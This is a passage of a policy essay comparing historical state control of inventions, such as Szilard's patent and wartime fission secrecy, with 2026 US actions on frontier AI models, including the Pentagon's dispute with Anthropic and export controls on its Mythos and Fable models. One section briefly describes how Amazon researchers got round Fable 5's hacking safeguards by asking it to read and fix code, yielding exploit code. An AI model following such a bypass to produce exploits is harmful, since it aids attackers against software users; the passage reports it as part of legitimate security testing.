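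On 27 September 1935 Szilard explained his ideas at the War Office's research department in Woolwich. The Director of Artillery replied by letter that there appeared to be "no reason to keep the specification secret" as far as the department was concerned (Coombes, 1935). In February 1936 the Admiralty accepted the patent, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, which calls Szilard the legally recognised inventor of the atomic bomb.

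The patent does not support that title. The historian Alex Wellerstein concludes on his blog, Restricted Data, that it described neither a bomb nor really a reactor. Szilard's main example was a chain of reactions in carbon and beryllium that depended on a double neutron, a particle nobody had detected. Each reaction would have set off only one more, so the chain could not have grown into an explosion. Szilard also described chains that would multiply, but he knew of no element that could sustain one. He named uranium and thorium as candidates in an early draft, for partly mistaken reasons, but cut the passage.

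Wellerstein thinks the War Office was reasonable to dismiss Szilard's chain-reaction patent before anyone had discovered fission, given the evidence it had. The Admiralty kept the patent secret until 1949, although it would have been of no practical use to an enemy, and the secrecy did little harm. The work mattered mainly because it prepared Szilard, who had been thinking about chain reactions for more than five years when he heard about fission in January 1939.

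### The physicists' agreement

In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard put the idea to him in New York in 1939.

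Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely, but Szilard thought it was safer to assume it would work. In March, experiments at Columbia showed that a splitting uranium nucleus releases about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look just possible. Fermi still believed that scientists had a duty to publish, but he agreed to accept a majority vote, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers.

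Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan, as did the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States.

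Joliot refused. His team cabled on about 5 April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported similar work in Washington. That report was about a different and harmless kind of neutron, but the French had other reasons to refuse. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to the plan. If his group lost the credit for its discoveries, it might lose funding for research on nuclear power, which he thought was much closer than a bomb. Most physicists then assumed a bomb would need tons of natural uranium, and they were right that such a weapon was impractical.

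On 22 April the French group published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart writes that the estimate prompted scientists in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union to alert their governments, which led to official research programmes. By then the Columbia group had given up withholding its results and published its own papers.

After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States kept publishing. The US government's uranium committee took no action on secrecy, so Szilard tried to persuade individual authors to withhold their papers. He withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor in February 1940. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, got Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons,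 so a reactor could use it to slow them down. In May, Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper explaining how a reactor could make a new element, later named plutonium, that would undergo fission.

But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published the first step of that process in a letter by two Berkeley physicists, who hadn't seen the connection with fission. Protests came from as far away as Britain. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had begun writing to journal editors with a more formal plan. Editors would send papers on fission to his committee, which would release the harmless ones and pass the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Authors would get their original dates and public credit when the papers appeared. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The plutonium discoverers' papers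 stayed unpublished until after the war, according to Inference (2021). Breit had no legal power, and the government took no part.

### What the silence achieved

The strongest argument for the physicists' secrecy is that German scientists might have used graphite, a form of carbon, in their reactors if they had seen the withheld measurement. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) challenges the usual story that the German physicist Walther Bothe made a mistake when he measured graphite. It argues that Bothe and Fermi both used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, and that Bothe was right to consider German graphite impractical. If so, the Germans needed purer graphite more than a better measurement. They might still have learned from the American figure that purer graphite was worth making, so the secrecy may have helped, but by less than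 the traditional account suggests. It also harmed friendly researchers in Britain, who went on regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American, British and German journals no longer mentioned fission, and correctly inferred that scientists there were working on something in secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort, according to *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990). Igor Golovin, who had worked on the Soviet bomb, thought the letter may have played some role in restarting research. A New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb is more doubtful that the letter alone would have made a difference.

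A Soviet spy in London reported in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to a summary of Holloway's work by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Stalin authorised new atomic research a year later, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry*. Openly published research had also helped to alert the Soviet Union. In February 1941 Maslov argued for military use of atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), based on recent papers, "most of them published abroad".

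### How much the three cases can show

Neglect did harm in both aviation and fission research, but state control might not have prevented it. The US Army was weak in the air in 1917 mainly because it had not bought aeroplanes, and a ban on selling them abroad would not have given it any. The French paper of April 1939 is a better example of harm from uncontrolled knowledge, since it helped to start a German programme, but an American law could not have stopped Joliot from publishing in a British journal.

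The physicists showed that voluntary restraint can come before legal control, in this case six years before the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It worked in unusual conditions. The field was small, a few editors controlled publication, and German troops were overrunning France when Breit wrote his letters. A year earlier, many of the same people had tried much the same plan, and it failed because one laboratory refused to go along.

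Officials both underestimated and overestimated military value. The Army's board dismissed the Wrights' aeroplane, which already flew, while the Admiralty kept secret a patent for a method that could not have worked. These cases are famous, so they can't show how often officials make such mistakes. The board had received many proposals for flying machines and perpetual motion, and its standard refusal was nearly always correct. When the Army advertised for an aeroplane in 1907, more than 40 people replied, most of them quacks. A policy of controlling every invention that might matter in war would have covered the Wrights, but also many inventors whose machines never flew.

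## What do these cases tell us about government control of AI models?

Between February and August 2026 the US government blacklisted one AI developer as a military supplier, restricted exports of that developer's newest models and asked another developer to delay a launch. These steps concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies built them, as private inventors built the first aeroplanes. But the armed forces were already using AI models, so officials mostly had to guess what the newest ones would add and who else might get them.

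### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic. The company's terms let the armed forces use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

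In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI would do for surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might expose military systems to spying or sabotage, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions, on the ground that Claude was essential to national security.

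About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then applied the label and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the other statute (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The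 majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Lin's ruling remained in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would grant the request. The full court had reversed smaller panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

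This dispute was close to the opposite of anticipatory control. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", so he did not doubt its military value. The company was limiting military use, and the government wanted those limits removed. Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may decline the government's business but may not keep control over lawful military uses of a mission-critical product. That would be a strong argument if Anthropic could have switched Claude off during an operation, but it did not have the access to do so. The Pentagon was also free to buy from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help it change suppliers. The ban on contractors went much further than changing suppliers. The CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands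 the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling left contractors unsure what else might count as a supply chain risk.

### From Mythos to the June letter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems first.

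Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The NSA would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access before any other outside partner. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order stated that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing of new AI models.

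On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 had few safeguards and went to trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either version. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check users' nationality that fast, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

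Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that a particular export needs a licence. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of computer chips and chip-making equipment. Using one for an AI model was new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives Lutnick's two legal grounds: the power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

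Both grounds were open to challenge. Users of Fable 5 received answers over the internet but never the model itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner, including an Anthropic engineer in California with a Canadian passport.

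House members asked in a letter published on 18 June whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law sets for emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping public notice can make practical sense in an emergency, since notice might have told attackers about the flaw before anyone had fixed it, but consulting other agencies in private would not have carried that risk.

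### How the restriction ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes his wording, which covered "deemed exports", meaning disclosures to foreigners inside the United States. He therefore did not give up the claim that answering a foreign user's question is an export. Fable 5, the safer version, stayed blocked four days longer than Mythos 5 did for these partners. Releasing Mythos 5 to them first made some sense, because they ran and defended critical infrastructure and the officials knew who they were.

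Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to his letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for "future models". In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government early access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. A licence might contain similar terms, but Anthropic accepted these to get the controls lifted.

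No court ruled on the letter while it was in force. One customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn it, but the letter's withdrawal probably left the judge little to decide. The government had avoided a ruling on its powers in much the same way in the *Progressive* and Bernstein cases.

### What officials knew in June

By then the military value of AI models in general was already known. The Pentagon had used them, and hackers linked to China had used an Anthropic product in 2025. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An army that could not build such a model would want one.

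It was much less clear that foreign spies could get this ability from Fable 5. The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its faults. The company later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

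Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back on sale, but it named the models, so other researchers could repeat the work. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but causes more refusals of harmless coding requests. If the tests are right, Chinese intelligence could already get everything the letter kept from it from a Chinese company.

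The remaining fear was of future misuse. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown thought this fear had a factual basis, given the models' reported offensive abilities, though it found the order's worldwide reach unprecedented. Officials could also argue that one way round the safeguards suggested there were others. A company can restore a suspended service but cannot undo an attack already planned with its help. Like Judge Warren's reasoning in the *Progressive* case, this argument leaves out how likely the harm is.

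Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating such bypasses. The first criterion is how far a bypass takes the user beyond widely available tools. Satellite regulators apply nearly the same test when they check whether foreign companies sell similar pictures. Applied on 12 June, this criterion would have favoured leaving Fable 5 on sale and guarding Mythos 5. But the scale will rate the products of the companies drafting it, so the government would need to test the results itself.

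### Voluntary in name?

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

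The White House finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for in August, but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Semafor reported that officials had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that developers were to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a coalition from left and right that wanted the framework published, and noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. In October, Conner asked whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

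The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the executive order, the June letter, the delay to GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together amount to licensing that Congress never authorised. It calls the June letter a stark contradiction of the order's promise. Legally this is too strong, because the promise applied only to one section of the order, and another clause preserved departments' existing powers under other laws, such as the export law Lutnick used. The Center's argument is stronger on the practical effect. When officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, it had already seen its closest rival lose its best product for two weeks, and a firm in that position may well treat a request as an order. Satellite companies were in a similar position when the government asked them to withhold pictures of Iran.

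The case for secrecy is that if the threshold were published, developers could learn how to score just below it and adversaries could learn what American officials worry about. Semafor's columnist defended secrecy differently, arguing that the science of testing is so young that there is little to hide. He thought the framework's real use was to give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence. But if there is little to hide, publishing the procedure would do little harm, and the government could keep the test questions classified. Satellite companies could at least read the 1994 policy that governed them.

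Congress had not settled any of this. The Remote Access Security Act, pending in June, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled technology. Its supporters evidently think Congress needs to give the department that power, although Lutnick assumed in his letter that he already had it. By August members had also introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center describes as early attempts to set rules for restricting models.

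### Closed models, open models and chips

Encryption software is a good comparison for only some AI models. Zimmermann's PGP spread abroad because anyone could copy it. Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control, and users send it questions. One letter to Anthropic therefore cut off every user within hours, which export officials in the 1990s could not have done with an encryption program. In this respect, a closed model resembles a commercial satellite, whose owner can stop delivering pictures.

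Open-weight models are like encryption software in that nobody can recall them once they are published. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with suitable computers can run a model whose weights are public. Nobody can recall weights stolen from a closed model either, so protecting developers' computers may matter more than deciding who can ask the model questions.

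RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, reports that open-weight models have sharply narrowed the gap with closed frontier models. Some are approaching frontier systems in tests of hacking ability, though closed models are still better at the hardest work of exploiting flaws. The gap is usually estimated in months. If the nearest rival is six months behind, a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of a developer's market lead, and the 90 days in the May draft would have used up half. During the wait, defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. This is a reason to briefly delay a model like Mythos, which has no equal abroad, but not to hold back a model whose abilities foreigners can already download.

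The nuclear comparison is weakest on materials. Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, because training a frontier model takes very large numbers of them and few companies can make the best ones. The United States already restricts their sale to China. But a country that steals a bomb design still needs just as much uranium to build the bomb, while a country that copies a model can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Chips also have many ordinary uses, and Chinese firms are getting better at making their own. Chip controls can therefore slow a rival's training of new models, but they do little to stop it from using a model that has already leaked.

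AI also differs from atomic energy in who paid for it and who understands it. In 1946 the government had paid for nearly all nuclear research and held nearly all the secrets. Private investors have paid for the leading AI models, and the companies that make them know more than officials about how they work and fail. Officials need the companies' cooperation even to test the models. The government has influence as a customer, as it has over satellite companies, but it buys a smaller share of what AI developers sell. That may be why Hegseth also tried to put pressure on Anthropic through defence contractors. Judge Lin compared his ban to a "secondary boycott", because it punished Anthropic through companies that had no part in the dispute.

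### Should AI research be born secret?

One proposal drawing on this history would extend the Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule to some AI research. The best argument for it is that a rival could learn a method for training models with much less computing power and use it to build a powerful model with the chips it already had. Export controls on chips would then be much less effective. Frontier developers already keep many methods as trade secrets, so the rule would probably affect them less than it would affect universities and small firms that publish.

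The old objections would apply with more force, because AI researchers work in universities and companies around the world. Fission research was easy to identify, but a method that makes an AI model better at hacking may also make it better at writing spreadsheets, so researchers would find it hard to tell which work was restricted. Chinese laboratories would still be free to find and publish the same method. AI also lacks a small group of editors like the one that made the physicists' silence possible in 1940.

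A narrower use of the Atomic Energy Act is more plausible. Zhang and Henderson, the Princeton researchers who analyzed the *Progressive* case, think the Act may already cover what an AI model writes about nuclear weapons. Applying it that way would restrict a defined body of dangerous knowledge without making AI research secret. The Energy Department would still have to show that a model's answer was more useful to a bomb maker than the library material that young physicists at Livermore used to design a bomb in the 1960s.

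### Public ownership

A second proposal is for the state to own the most capable models or their makers, as it owned all fissionable material until 1964. Supporters can point out that Anthropic, a private company, was deciding the terms on which an elected government could use a tool of war and intelligence. A public owner would at least answer to voters. Trump and other officials have favoured taking stakes in AI developers, according to RUSI, after the government acquired 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

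The Pentagon dispute is also the best argument against state ownership. Anthropic defended limits on surveillance of Americans and on autonomous killing, and the public learned of the disagreement because the company could refuse. If the state had owned the developer, the officials who wanted the limits removed could have removed them without negotiating. Greene complained in 1919 that a naval monopoly would keep the opportunities of radio for the Navy, and the same complaint would apply to AI.

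Government ownership also seems unnecessary in emergencies. The government took over the radio stations in 1917 without buying them, and Lutnick shut down two models in an afternoon although the government owned no part of Anthropic. The government can evidently stop a dangerous model quickly already, but it lacks a clear law on when it may do so.

### Free by default, or licensed by law

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has long opposed such state control. He argues for "permissionless innovation", meaning that people may try new technologies unless someone makes a strong case that they will cause serious harm. Trump made a similar promise in an executive order ten days before the June letter, boasting that his administration refused to stifle AI "with overly burdensome regulation". The Amazon report did not meet Thierer's standard, since Anthropic knew of no harm from the bypass.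 Mythos might meet it, because a model that can break into most computers is a more specific danger than the harms officials feared from academic papers on cryptography, and developers can measure that danger before release.

Governments have options between secret control and no control. Anthropic, the company that the June letter hurt most, says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the restriction. Anthropic might gain from strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, and the Center opposes the current administration,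 but they reached similar positions despite these different interests. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could act without a new law by publishing the technical features that concern it in an existing holding category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know what the government considers dangerous.

The 2020 satellite rules are one possible model because their restrictions ease as foreign sellers catch up and their temporary conditions expire. AI changes faster than satellites, so conditions on AI models would have to expire within weeks or months instead of three years. Congress would also have to make that time limit hold in a crisis, unlike the one-year limit on patent secrecy orders.
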